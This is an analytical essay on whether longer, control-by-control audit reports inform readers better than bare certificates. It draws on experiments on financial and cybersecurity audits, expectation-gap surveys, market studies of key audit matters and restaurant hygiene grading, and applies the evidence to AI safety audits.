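Longer reports also change where people look. In an eye-tracking experiment on audit reports that highlighted either one or three matters, readers reached the related parts of the accounts sooner and paid them more attention, but when the report highlighted three, they paid less attention to the remaining parts. Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues also tracked the eyes of professional loan officers. They found that a paragraph in which the auditor doubted that the company would survive drew attention to the audit report, especially when one of the four largest accounting firms had signed the report. The officers quickly turned to the information mentioned in the paragraph.

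Even professional lenders have limited attention, so anything an auditor highlights is likely to take time away from something else. Highlighting helps a bank if it draws attention to the filter's failure outside English. But if the auditor highlights the missed incident drill instead, the bank may be less likely to notice the filter's failure than if nothing had been highlighted. An auditor writing for many kinds of customers can't know which finding matters most to each. The auditor could reduce the problem by listing every exception together at the front, in a fixed format, with the languages, products or users affected.

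Readers may pay more attention to a report and change their beliefs without changing their decisions. *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019) reports that people saw less risk in an investment as the accountant's involvement rose from none to a full audit, but the amount they were willing to invest did not seem to change. Christensen and colleagues did find that a critical audit matter paragraph changed readers' investment decisions, but their experiment could not show whether the new decisions were better.

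### Experiments with cybersecurity reports

Cybersecurity examinations resemble AI audits more closely because both concern controls that must withstand attackers. In *Assure or Insure Cyber Risk?*, Gauch and Quick ran an experiment with 100 British retail investors, varying whether a company had obtained assurance on its cybersecurity and whether it had bought insurance against cyber risks. Both assurance and insurance had a positive effect on investors.

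AIUC-1 similarly pairs a certificate with insurance. If customers respond as these investors did, a vendor could gain from advertising both without publishing any test results. However, investors and customers need different things from insurance. A policy that pays the vendor after a breach protects the vendor's share value, but it may do nothing for a shop whose customers' data has leaked unless the policy or the contract also covers the shop.

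A second experiment, summarised in the American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Cybersecurity Risk Management Examinations and Cybersecurity Incidents*, used the AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination. When the same firm audited a company's accounts and examined its cybersecurity, investors at first thought the auditor more competent, because it could apply what it learned from one job to the other. If the company later suffered a cybersecurity incident, this advantage reversed.

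Auditors who take on AI work could face the same reversal. An agent with a favourable report will sometimes fail, and customers may then doubt the auditor's other work. This gives auditors a selfish reason to publish exceptions. A bank that had already read about a weak filter would find it harder to accuse the auditor of concealing it.

The two experiments varied whether an examination or a policy existed, or which firm did the work. Neither compared a short cybersecurity report with a detailed one. They support the view that a bare certificate can influence people, which helps to explain why vendors want one, but they don't show whether a table of tests would have led those people to more accurate judgments.

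### How far the results apply to AI audits

Many of the participants were students, retail investors or people recruited online. A bank's security team has more expertise and, unlike any participant, can ask the vendor questions. It might well notice a missing procedure that MBA students overlooked. A small shop choosing a customer-service agent may be only as prepared as the students, or less. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the public and small deployers than about large deployers.

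Some of these studies did use professionals, including loan officers, bankers and analysts. *Impact of assurance and assurer's professional affiliation on financial analysts' assessment* also used financial analysts, from Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. But an analyst judging whether information is credible has a different task from an engineer deciding whether to add a second filter. The engineer may ignore the auditor's overall opinion and read just one row of the table.

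The experiments also used short materials. Bhaskar and colleagues asked about a single disclosure on water, whereas a full AIUC-1 report can run to about 100 pages. Experiments like these can't show how many pages a reader will tolerate, or whether people search a long table for the few controls they care about. The eye-tracking results make overload plausible, but they involved three highlighted matters, far fewer than 40 controls.

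The participants had nothing at stake, and someone who will be blamed for a bad purchase has more reason to read carefully than a student answering a questionnaire. But the researchers also handed each participant a report and sometimes checked that they had read it, so the results could be biased in either direction. In focus groups cited by ASC, a committee of auditing academics, retail investors said that they relied on secondary sources for financial data and didn't look for the auditor's report. For them, the wording matters less than whether a journalist or an analyst passes the findings on.

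The most serious weakness of these experiments is their choice of outcome. Researchers usually measured confidence or willingness to invest, and more confidence is good only if the company deserves it. In a better test for AI audits, researchers would give each software buyer a certificate, a summary or a control-by-control report on the same vendor, which would have one weakness that mattered to the buyer's business. They would then record how many buyers found the weakness and asked for a safeguard. If 50 per cent of one document's readers and 70 per cent of another's found it, about 93 readers per document would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Testing all three documents would take about 280 participants, not many more than the 227 whom Bhaskar and colleagues tested, though software buyers would be considerably harder to recruit than students.

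## Surveys of what people think an audit means

Most people who hear that a company has passed an audit never see the report, so what they already believe about audits may matter more than the report's wording. Accounting researchers have surveyed these beliefs for about fifty years, and other researchers have more recently asked similar questions about labels on AI systems.

### The expectation gap from Liggio to Porter

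In 1974, Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, defined the "expectation gap" as the difference between the performance that accountants expected and the performance that users of accounts expected. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019) reproduces his definition. *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1997) cites Tweedie's 1987 account of what the public wanted from auditors, which included a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency and a safety net for general financial well-being. Tweedie concluded that people misunderstood the basics of an audit.

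Brenda Porter, a New Zealand researcher, thought the early definitions were too narrow because they ignored the possibility that auditors do their job badly. She compared what people expected of auditors with how well they thought auditors performed. Her mail survey, published in 1993, covered 30 possible duties. The respondents included auditors, company officers and analysts from the financial community, and lawyers, journalists and members of the public from outside it.

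Porter then needed a way to tell fair expectations from unfair ones. In her thesis, *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, a duty is reasonable only if it fits the auditor's role in society and is worth what it costs to perform. This test divides the gap into three parts:

| Part of the gap | Meaning | Share | Possible equivalent in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
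| Deficient standards | People reasonably expect a duty that no rule requires | 50% | No rule makes the auditor test a filter in Spanish |
| Unreasonable expectations | People expect a duty that fails Porter's test | 34% | A shop expects a guarantee that the agent will never leak data |
| Deficient performance | People think auditors perform a required duty badly | 16% | The auditor must check a sample of departed employees' accounts but checks only one |

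Porter recommended a different remedy for each part of the gap: education and clearer communication to reduce unreasonable expectations, broader standards to add the missing duties, and stricter enforcement to improve poor work. By her figures, even a perfectly worded certificate would leave about two thirds of the gap in place. For example, a customer who learns from the certificate that nobody tested the filter in Spanish will no longer be mistaken, but will still want the test.

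More detailed reports could help with the other two thirds, though only indirectly. A control-by-control report can show problems that a summary certificate leaves out. For example, customers can press for broader criteria if they see that the auditor used only English prompts, and a regulator can question the work if the auditor checked only one account.

The exact percentages deserve less weight than the division itself. Somebody who thinks that more duties are worth their cost would count part of the gap as "deficient standards" rather than "unreasonable expectations". The 16 per cent also reflects how well respondents thought auditors performed, which many of them could not check. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of later surveys, lists a Libyan study with almost the same split as Porter's (49, 36 and 15 per cent). It also lists a comparison in which unreasonable expectations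 were the main cause of the gap in Britain and deficient standards were the main cause in New Zealand.

Dennis argues in *What Do You Expect?* that vague use of the word "expectation" has also made the problem harder to understand and resolve. A bank may expect an auditor to test Spanish prompts because it believes auditors do so, or because it believes they should. An accurate description of the audit can correct the first belief but has no bearing on the second.

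### What the public thinks auditors do

ACCA, a global association of accountants, surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of 11 countries in 2019. Only 34 per cent correctly identified an auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. The share ranged from 48 per cent in Greece to 25 per cent in the UK.

The question had four answers, so random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and the British result is no better than that. If everybody who didn't know the answer had guessed at random, an overall score of 34 per cent would mean that only about 12 per cent knew it. But the question was fairly hard. One of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that the accounts contain no material mistakes, and someone who chose it had understood most of what an audit involves.

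Other answers showed more serious misunderstandings. Fifty-five per cent agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job properly, and in Malaysia 75 per cent did. But a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt because nobody wants its products. The wording of the question may have encouraged people to agree, but 35 per cent also chose the statement that auditors should always detect and report any fraud over one that acknowledged the limits of an audit.

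Among respondents who correctly identified the auditor's role, 46 per cent accepted that auditors can't always find even material fraud, compared with 18 per cent of those who thought that an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts. This is a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as whether they have worked in finance. Pierce and Kilcommins have somewhat better evidence that teaching helps. They surveyed Irish business students at the start and end of an academic year, and misunderstanding fell significantly among those who had studied auditing but not among the others, though few customers of an AI vendor will take a course in auditing first.

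ACCA accepts that some accountants have used the public's ignorance as an excuse for resisting change, but rejects the excuse. Accountancy Age's *Brydon and the audit gap* quotes a stronger objection, that blaming expectations is "self-serving" and that auditing has a "delivery gap". Sir Donald Brydon, who reviewed British auditing for the government, also called the expectation gap a distraction. AI auditors could make the same excuse. If an agent with a favourable report leaks customers' data, the auditor may say the public misunderstood the report, even when a competent test would have found the leak.

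### Users who value the audit but don't read the report

For *Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report* (2011), Gray, Turner and colleagues held focus groups with chief financial officers, bankers, analysts, non-professional investors and external auditors. Users of accounts valued the audit but did not read the whole auditor's report. Neither they nor the auditors were clear about what the report was meant to communicate or how much assurance it gave.

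According to *Auditor's report needs significant changes* (Nealon, 2012), a university summary of the research, users typically regarded the auditor's report as boilerplate. They checked whether the opinion was favourable and whether one of the four largest accounting firms had signed it. If the report didn't mention fraud, they assumed the auditor had tested for it thoroughly, which auditors did not have to do.

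If an AI audit certificate doesn't mention languages, accuracy or deliberate misuse, customers could make the dangerous assumption that the auditor covered all three. Leaving out a limitation may therefore mislead readers more than leaving out a good result.

These users were ignoring boilerplate, and they suggested replacing the plain pass or fail with a grading scheme, so their behavior doesn't show that nobody would read a more detailed report. In CFA Institute's *Independent Auditor's Report Survey Results* (2010), a survey by the professional body for investment analysts, one respondent cared only whether the report was "clean" because the rest was boilerplate, while another wrote that "more detail on findings and testing performed would be helpful". A respondent to CFA Institute's *Usefulness of Independent Auditor's Report Survey Results* (2011) wanted an overview of what the auditor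 had reviewed, but not in enough detail to reveal proprietary information.

A corporate software buyer might answer more like these commenters than like the general public. A bank's purchasing team may also check that a vendor's SOC 2 report has a clean opinion and a familiar signature, then file it. But a few comments or focus groups can't show what share of investors or software buyers reads the reports.

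Survey respondents can also ask for more detail without having to pay for it. The focus group participants recognised that their suggestions could raise audit fees and increase auditors' risks. In ACCA's survey, 70 per cent wanted audits to evolve to prevent company failures, but when asked about paying for their recommendations, only 34 per cent chose a small increase in fees.

Users may also assume that an auditor approved things the auditor never examined. Quick describes a 2012 American survey by Bedard and colleagues in which many investors, including professionals, wrongly believed that auditors had checked information outside the accounts. An AI vendor's customers could likewise assume that a certification badge on a web page covers everything on that page.

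### What people read into an AI label

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, provided some of the first evidence on such labels. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about six uses of AI. Three had low stakes, such as recommending music, and three had high stakes, such as diagnosing an illness. A label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

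The researchers used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data, but it did less to ease their concerns about the AI's performance. They strongly preferred independent audits. They also pointed out that a word such as "fairness" can mean different things.

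Their doubts about performance were sensible. The label's reliability criteria include keeping a service running, but none of its four categories is devoted to diagnostic accuracy. A patient could reasonably trust a labelled system more with medical records, but the label gives much less reason to trust the system's diagnosis. The survey measured overall trust and willingness to use the AI, so it can't show how many people distinguished between the two kinds of trust. The same people also judged AI with and without the label, which may have made the purpose of the study obvious to them.

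Labels had less effect in later research. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't affect people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood seals of verification the least. A new certification scheme may therefore gain little from its badge until people know who issues it.

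People who work with AI want something more specific. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, including software developers, managers and researchers, about labels that graded image-recognition models on properties such as predictive quality and energy use. The labels were modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. One engineer compared using them to shopping for a washing machine and called them "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Another thought a label was perfect for deciding which model to try first.

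The interviewees liked the simplicity but differed in how much detail they needed and whether they preferred outside certification or the developer's own. Fischer and colleagues recommend interactive labels that each reader can adapt. For an AI audit, this could be a one-page public summary that lets a bank select "Spanish" and see the relevant tests. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and five of the 16 interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers.

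Some participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that identify AI-generated images, hadn't considered that a label might be wrong. Once they learned about mislabelling, they considered it a serious threat, and the results strongly suggest that people lose trust in labels after encountering wrong ones. People could similarly trust an AI certificate too much until its first public failure and too little afterwards.

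### Beliefs and behaviour

Surveys record what people say they believe, which may not predict what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,610 people to see either no label or one of three warnings on an AI system prone to flattery. The two more explicit warnings made people trust the system slightly less. Even for the largest effect, a randomly chosen person who saw no label would be more trusting than one who saw the warning only about 55 per cent of the time. The warnings had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced people.

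A warning on a certificate could also worry people without changing what they do. For example, a shop owner might read that nobody tested an AI agent in Spanish, tell a surveyor that this was worrying, and still sign the contract.

A 2009 study of Iranian bank loan officers by Noghondari and Foong, included in Quick's review, found that officers with a wider expectation gap made worse lending decisions. Accounting knowledge narrowed the gap, but experience did not. If software buyers are similar, a purchasing manager who has collected SOC 2 reports for ten years may understand them no better than a new colleague. The study can't show that the misunderstanding caused the worse decisions, since less able officers might do worse on both measures.

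Quick also warns that survey participants can easily guess what a researcher is looking for, which may bias their answers. Someone who is asked whether auditors should prevent disasters has an obvious reason to say yes.

### Possible meanings of "AI safety certified"

Suppose the vendor with 40 controls advertises its agent as "AI safety certified". The auditor gave a favourable opinion on the controls over one year, and none of the 40 concerned the accuracy of the agent's answers. The surveys on audits and labels make several misreadings plausible:

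| What a lay reader may think | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| The agent will not cause harm | Judged that the controls met the criteria in all material respects, despite three exceptions |
| Its answers are correct | Did not test accuracy |
| It is equally safe in every language | Sent 50 harmful prompts that were not in English, of which the filter missed six, and gave no separate result for Spanish |
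| It is safe today | Examined a period that has ended, possibly before the vendor changed the model |
| My bank uses it safely | Did not test the bank's own controls |
| Somebody looked for deception by the vendor | Did not investigate whether staff had hidden evidence |
| The auditor checked every safety claim on the website | Checked only the claims within the scope of the audit |
| The government approved it | Worked for the vendor, without any government approval |

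A certificate can't rule out every mistake on this list without becoming a long report, but it could address those that would matter most if customers acted on them. For this vendor, it might read: "The controls met the stated criteria during the year, but we did not test the accuracy of answers or report results for individual languages." The vendor should have to repeat these limits wherever it displays the badge.

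## Market data on longer financial audit reports

Until 2013, investors in a listed company usually got a standard audit report containing the auditor's opinion and almost nothing specific to the company. Regulators then made auditors also describe the hardest parts of each audit, first in Britain, then in dozens of other countries and finally in the United States. Because thousands of companies switched on known dates, researchers could check whether share prices, trading or the accounts changed. Unlike the participants in laboratory experiments on critical audit matters, these investors had real money at stake.

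### What auditors had to add

Posner describes the old British audit report as two paragraphs of boilerplate that hardly varied between companies. Britain's Financial Reporting Council began requiring more from auditors of companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange. These auditors had to describe the risks of material misstatement (seriously wrong accounts) that most affected the audit, disclose their materiality threshold, and explain the scope of their work.

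The IAASB followed in 2015 with ISA 701, its standard on "key audit matters". These are the most significant matters in the audit, chosen from those the auditor has discussed with the directors who oversee its work. For each one, the auditor explains why it mattered and how the audit dealt with it. By January 2020, 67 jurisdictions had adopted the IAASB's new reporting rules. Britain brought its own rule into line and extended it to smaller companies in 2017.

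The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 3101*, requires auditors to report critical audit matters. PCAOB's *Auditor Reporting* calls this the most significant change to the auditor's report in over 70 years. Its definition of these matters is narrower than the international one because each matter must relate to an account or disclosure that is material to the financial statements.

| | British rule of 2013 | ISA 701 | AS 3101 |
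|---|---|---|---|
| First financial years covered | Ending from September 2013 | Ending from December 2016 | Ending from June 2019 |
| What the auditor describes | Main risks of material misstatement | Key audit matters | Critical audit matters |
| Other additions | Materiality threshold and scope | Vary by country | How long the auditor has served |
| Typical number of matters | Three or four | About two in Australia | One or two |

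The choice of rule can make a large difference to what an audit report discloses. *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021), a review of the research, gives the example of Unilever, whose 2019 accounts came with both kinds of report. The American report listed two matters, both on tax. The other listed the same two and three more, on revenue, investments in subsidiaries and intangible assets.

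Auditors can comply with any of these rules without disclosing what their tests found. In the United States, they can choose whether to report the outcome of their procedures. The market data therefore come from reports that are longer than a certificate but much less informative than a control-by-control report. An AI auditor following the same approach could write that the content filter was a difficult area and that the auditor tested it with 50 prompts, without disclosing that six got through.

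### Did investors react?

*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that had to adopt the new British report with companies on London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which did not yet have to, over the two years before the change and the two years after it. If share prices had started to move more around annual reports in both groups, something other than the new rule would probably have been the cause.

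They measured how far prices moved, up or down, and how many shares changed hands in the days around each annual report. Counting moves in both directions prevents good news at one company from cancelling out bad news at another. They found no significant change after the rule took effect. Investors also did not react more when the auditor's report was longer, listed more risks or included risks the company's audit committee had not mentioned.

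Lennox and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the risks that British auditors disclosed, including unexpected ones. They also found no slower reactions over periods of up to a year. Their sample gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average price change of about 0.19 per cent for each extra risk, which is £1.9 million for a company worth £1 billion. They are therefore unlikely to have missed a large effect.

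An effect is hard to find among large companies because so many analysts and journalists already follow them. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the AIM companies that joined in 2017. An earlier version, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, found only a marginal rise in trading, and this result depended heavily on how the researchers measured it.

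*Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report* (Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2022) used Hong Kong and mainland China as comparisons for each other, because Hong Kong introduced key audit matters a year earlier. It concluded that the new reports contained little information that was specific to the company or relevant to its value. Minutti-Meza worked on this study and both Gutierrez studies, so the three studies are not fully independent of one another or of his review. But Lennox and colleagues found the same in Britain, and the PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) found no average response among American investors.

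Some results point the other way. A dissertation on the British change, *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?*, found that the gap between better-informed and worse-informed investors narrowed, especially at companies investors knew less about. Minutti-Meza also describes a study by Porumb and colleagues in which British borrowers got less restrictive loan terms after the change. Lenders offered slightly better terms to borrowers whose auditors had listed fewer risks.

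The lending result may be the most relevant to AI deployers because lenders, like deployers, negotiate contracts and can add protections to them, while shareholders can mostly just buy or sell. But if customers reward short lists of risks, vendors will have a reason to press their auditors to keep the lists short.

*Critical Audit Matters* (2022), which covers the first large American companies to come under the rule, found that share prices were more volatile where auditors had written more about these matters. Investors may have mistaken a thorough description for a sign of danger. The simpler explanation is that companies with more complicated accounts are harder both to audit and to value, and a comparison between companies over less than a year can't rule this out.

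### Two explanations for the lack of a reaction

One explanation is that investors already knew about the risks the auditors disclosed. Lennox and colleagues found the vast majority of them in the companies' earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls.

The international standard makes this likely. Under ISA 701, auditors should avoid inappropriately giving "original information", meaning information about the company that the company has not already made public. An auditor who thinks readers need such information may encourage the company's managers to publish it instead. The PCAOB's staff give similar guidance but make an exception for information needed to explain the matter or how the audit addressed it.

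The other explanation is that the text is too generic to be useful. KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a British construction and services company, covered contract revenue and goodwill, both central to later allegations about its accounts. KPMG explained that contract revenue depended on estimates, marked the risk as lower than in 2015 and listed seven procedures that Minutti-Meza calls generic. In 2017 Carillion wrote off more than £1 billion of contracts, and in January 2018 it collapsed. The report could have shown an investor where to look, but not whether the estimates were cautious or optimistic.

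Minutti-Meza read the longer reports on 11 British companies that later had scandals, and on the German payments company Wirecard. He thought none of the reports would have alerted investors to poor accounts. In its report on Wirecard's 2018 accounts, the accounting firm EY mentioned a whistleblower's allegations but said its work had led to no reservations about how the company had accounted for them. These cases show the risk of generic text, but he chose them because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often longer reports help. No report format could have revealed a problem that the auditor had missed.

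Some investors complain about the wording. The PCAOB surveyed 53 investors in 2022. Of those who gave a view, 60 per cent thought that critical audit matters contained enough detail about the audit, but only 40 per cent thought they were tailored to it. Several asked for more specific language and for the outcome of the auditor's procedures. A study in Minutti-Meza's review found that 70 per cent of companies in Australia had the same topics in their audit reports two years running. Some repetition is reasonable, since a mining company's hardest estimates may be the same every year, but readers learn little from it.

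Share price reactions to unexpected matters can help distinguish the two explanations. If investors already know most of the content, an unexpected matter should still move the price, but if the text is too vague, it might not. *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) tested this by predicting which matters each company's auditor would report. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the disclosures on average gave investors no new information, but investors reacted negatively to unexpected ones. This supports the first explanation in the United States, though the British study found no reaction to unexpected risks.

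Prices may also stay the same because the auditor dealt with the problem. If the auditor has checked and accepted a difficult estimate, investors have no obvious reason to value the company differently. This explanation wouldn't apply to an exception in an AI audit.

Investors may have used the reports even if share prices didn't move. Of the investors in the PCAOB's survey who had read critical audit matters (about 30 at most), 80 per cent said they used them to identify risks, and some used them to decide what to ask managers. People who answer a survey on audit reports are probably unusually interested in them. But a bank that read about a weak filter in an AI safety attestation would also ask better questions, and a share price would be a poor measure of whether it had.

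### Why the reports stay generic

Auditors gain little by being more forthcoming. Minutti-Meza points out that longer reports have not noticeably raised audit fees, while a frank paragraph could cause a dispute with the client or give shareholders material for a lawsuit. Readers also find it hard to tell a good audit from a bad one, so a careful auditor can't count on winning business with a more revealing report.

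American auditors are reporting fewer critical audit matters (CAMs) over time. At the largest companies, the average fell from 1.69 per report in the first year to 1.43 in the third. At other companies, it fell from 1.23 in the first year to 1.12 in the second. Hood (2026) reports in *Is one CAM per audit report enough?* that the average has kept falling towards one.

A shorter list could be an improvement if auditors were leaving out trivial matters and writing more about the rest, but investors who advise the PCAOB don't think they are. *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026) describes the investors' report, in which they complain that auditors rarely state what they found and choose topics that are too routine. The investors want more matters, more figures and fuller descriptions of the work.

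The group prefers British reports, which often include conclusions and numbers. Elizabeth Mooney, an investor, nominated the accounting firm PwC's report on Rolls-Royce for the group's list of the most useful disclosures. She praised it for stating that the managers' estimates for long-term contracts were materially appropriate. Some British auditors go further and grade managers' estimates as cautious, balanced or optimistic. Such a grade might have been useful to Carillion's investors if the auditor had judged the estimates correctly. The British market studies don't settle whether such reports work better, because the main studies cover only the first two years, when auditors were still learning how to write the reports.

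In June 2026, the PCAOB asked whether it should look into the falling numbers and improve the content (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The audit industry recommended against a new project, arguing that critical audit matters were already meeting their objectives (CAQ, 2026, *Audit Insider*). The industry would have to do the extra work and bear any extra legal risk, so its opposition is unsurprising. The PCAOB acknowledges the disagreement and plans another review before deciding whether to act (PCAOB, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*).

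### How disclosure can change the company

A public report can have an effect even if hardly anyone reads it, because managers know what the auditor is about to publish. Burke and colleagues found that companies significantly changed the notes to their accounts that auditors referred to in critical audit matters. In a PCAOB survey of 920 audit partners, about a quarter said the company had changed its disclosures because of these matters. Most of those companies added detail or made minor changes to match the auditor's wording.

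Better notes are useful to investors even if the accounts themselves don't improve. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the accounts also improved in Britain. One of its measures was abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before the cash moves. They depend partly on managers' estimates, so unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are making the results look better than they are.

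Reid and colleagues found that abnormal accruals were smaller after the change and that fewer companies just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which can be another sign of manipulated figures. The prospect of a public report may have contributed to these changes by giving auditors more leverage in arguments with managers. Compliance Week, reporting on an early version of the study, said audits did not become significantly more expensive or slower.

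This is far from certain, though it would greatly help the case for detailed AI reports if true. Gutierrez and colleagues found no change in accruals. They also reported that the result of Reid and colleagues depended on the method of calculating accruals and the years included, and they could not reproduce the finding on forecasts. *Auditor, client and investor consequences of the enhanced auditor's report* (2022) lists two studies that found better accruals and three that found no significant change. Minutti-Meza co-wrote two of those three.

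Even if British accounts did improve, the longer auditor's report may not be the cause. Companies' audit committees had to start publishing their own descriptions of significant issues at about the same time, and a study of both changes together can't easily separate their effects. In the United States, only 3 per cent of audit partners at the largest companies, and less than 1 per cent at others, said the new rule had led them to change their audit procedures.

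Suppose the vendor with 40 controls learns from a draft report that readers will see the filter's six misses in 50 prompts. The vendor may repair the filter before publication, or it may add a sentence to its website about "continuing to improve multilingual coverage". The accounting evidence is stronger for changes in wording than for real improvements.

Longer reports have cost little to write. American audit partners estimated that critical audit matters took 1 to 2 per cent of total audit hours. For a $1 million AI audit, a similar share would be $10,000–$20,000. A full table of controls might cost more to prepare and clear for release, but the auditor has to record the tests and results anyway.

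### What carries over to AI developers

The best-supported explanation for why investors ignored longer audit reports is that they already knew the content. Listed companies publish accounts, describe their risks and explain their main estimates, and their managers answer analysts' questions. AI developers publish far less about their controls, so this explanation mostly doesn't apply to the results of AI audits. Readers of the AI vendor's website, for example, couldn't learn from it that the vendor's filter missed six of 50 harmful prompts.

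Investors barely reacted to longer audit reports on smaller British companies listed on AIM, even though they knew less about these companies than about large ones. This is a reason for some caution, but the auditing standard discouraged auditors from publishing anything new about the company, so the reports may have had little to offer even poorly informed readers. AI audit rules should not copy that restriction. If an auditor can describe a failed control only after the developer has disclosed it, the developer decides what goes into the most useful part of the report.

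Generic text is as much a problem in AI audits as in financial ones. Under the Illinois law, an auditor could satisfy the requirement for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls with text that could appear in every developer's report, every year: "Content filtering involves significant judgement. We evaluated the design of the filter and tested a sample of its responses." "We sent 50 harmful prompts in languages other than English, and the filter missed six" is shorter and much more useful. Rules would leave less room for boilerplate if they specified the facts an auditor must give, such as the number of tests and failures and the languages covered, instead of only asking for detail.

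Share prices also measure only whether news changes a company's value. A filter's weakness in Spanish might barely affect a large developer's value but still lead a bank to buy a second filter. To find out whether detailed AI reports help, researchers would need to track what deployers do after reading them, including the questions they ask, the safeguards they add and the contract terms they change.

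Researchers studying AI audits will have fewer companies to study than accounting researchers had. The Illinois audit rule will cover only a handful of developers, all from the same day in January 2028, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Researchers could still learn something by recording now what these developers publish about their controls and what their customers ask for, as a baseline for when the first audit reports appear.

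## Field studies of public grades, seals and published weaknesses

Researchers in other fields have measured food poisoning, spyware and deaths after heart attacks in places where outside assessments of sellers became public. The assessments ranged from a letter grade in a restaurant window to the death rate of each surgeon's patients. These studies come closer than share prices can to showing whether publishing an audit result makes anyone safer.

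### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant it inspected a card showing its grade. Inspectors started from 100 points and deducted a set number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. By the end of 1998, most of the county's restaurants were in cities that required them to display the card.

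In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by 5.3 per cent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Scores rose by 3.9 per cent where display was optional, though restaurants there may have expected it to become compulsory. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 per cent for a B and fell by 1 per cent for a C.

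Their most influential finding was a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that people cited the fall in admissions in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues show that the finding is probably wrong. While planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they noticed that admissions for food poisoning vary too much for even a 20 per cent fall to be easily detected, so they went back to the Californian data and extended them from five years to 26. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, and cases were already falling when the first grade cards went up. In 1998 the salmonella rate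 fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles County and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak did not reach. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties and found the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy at the time.

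In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen relative to northern and central California, but found no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have reduced illness in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt this. The main source of the outbreak appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and the supposed benefit appeared across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants had not yet received a grade card.

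Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on scores and revenue. Those findings are still decent evidence that a simple public mark can change what customers buy and give sellers a reason to seek a better mark. But there is little reason to believe that the Los Angeles grades made diners safer.

A single grade also suits restaurants better than AI agents, because nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen, while AI vendors' customers differ in what they need. Leslie warned that a standard rating of health insurers would not mean the same thing to everyone, since some people want low costs and others want the best care (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

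### Why grades drift upwards

When grading began in Los Angeles, 58 per cent of restaurants received an A. By 2003, 83 per cent did, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Cleaner kitchens may explain part of the increase, but inspectors also have some choice about how to record what they see.

*Making the Violation Fit the Punishment* (Makofske 2025) finds that inspectors in Los Angeles protect restaurants' grades by choosing how severely to rate violations. An unusually large number of scores are exactly 90, the lowest A. Some violations carry a deduction of either two or four points, depending on their severity, and inspectors were more likely to choose the smaller deduction if the larger one would have lowered the restaurant's grade. In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. Where the new penalty put a grade at risk,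 inspectors became 46 per cent more likely to record the milder violation. The inspectors who did this most seem to have been stricter than their colleagues in other respects, so replacing them might have made inspections worse.

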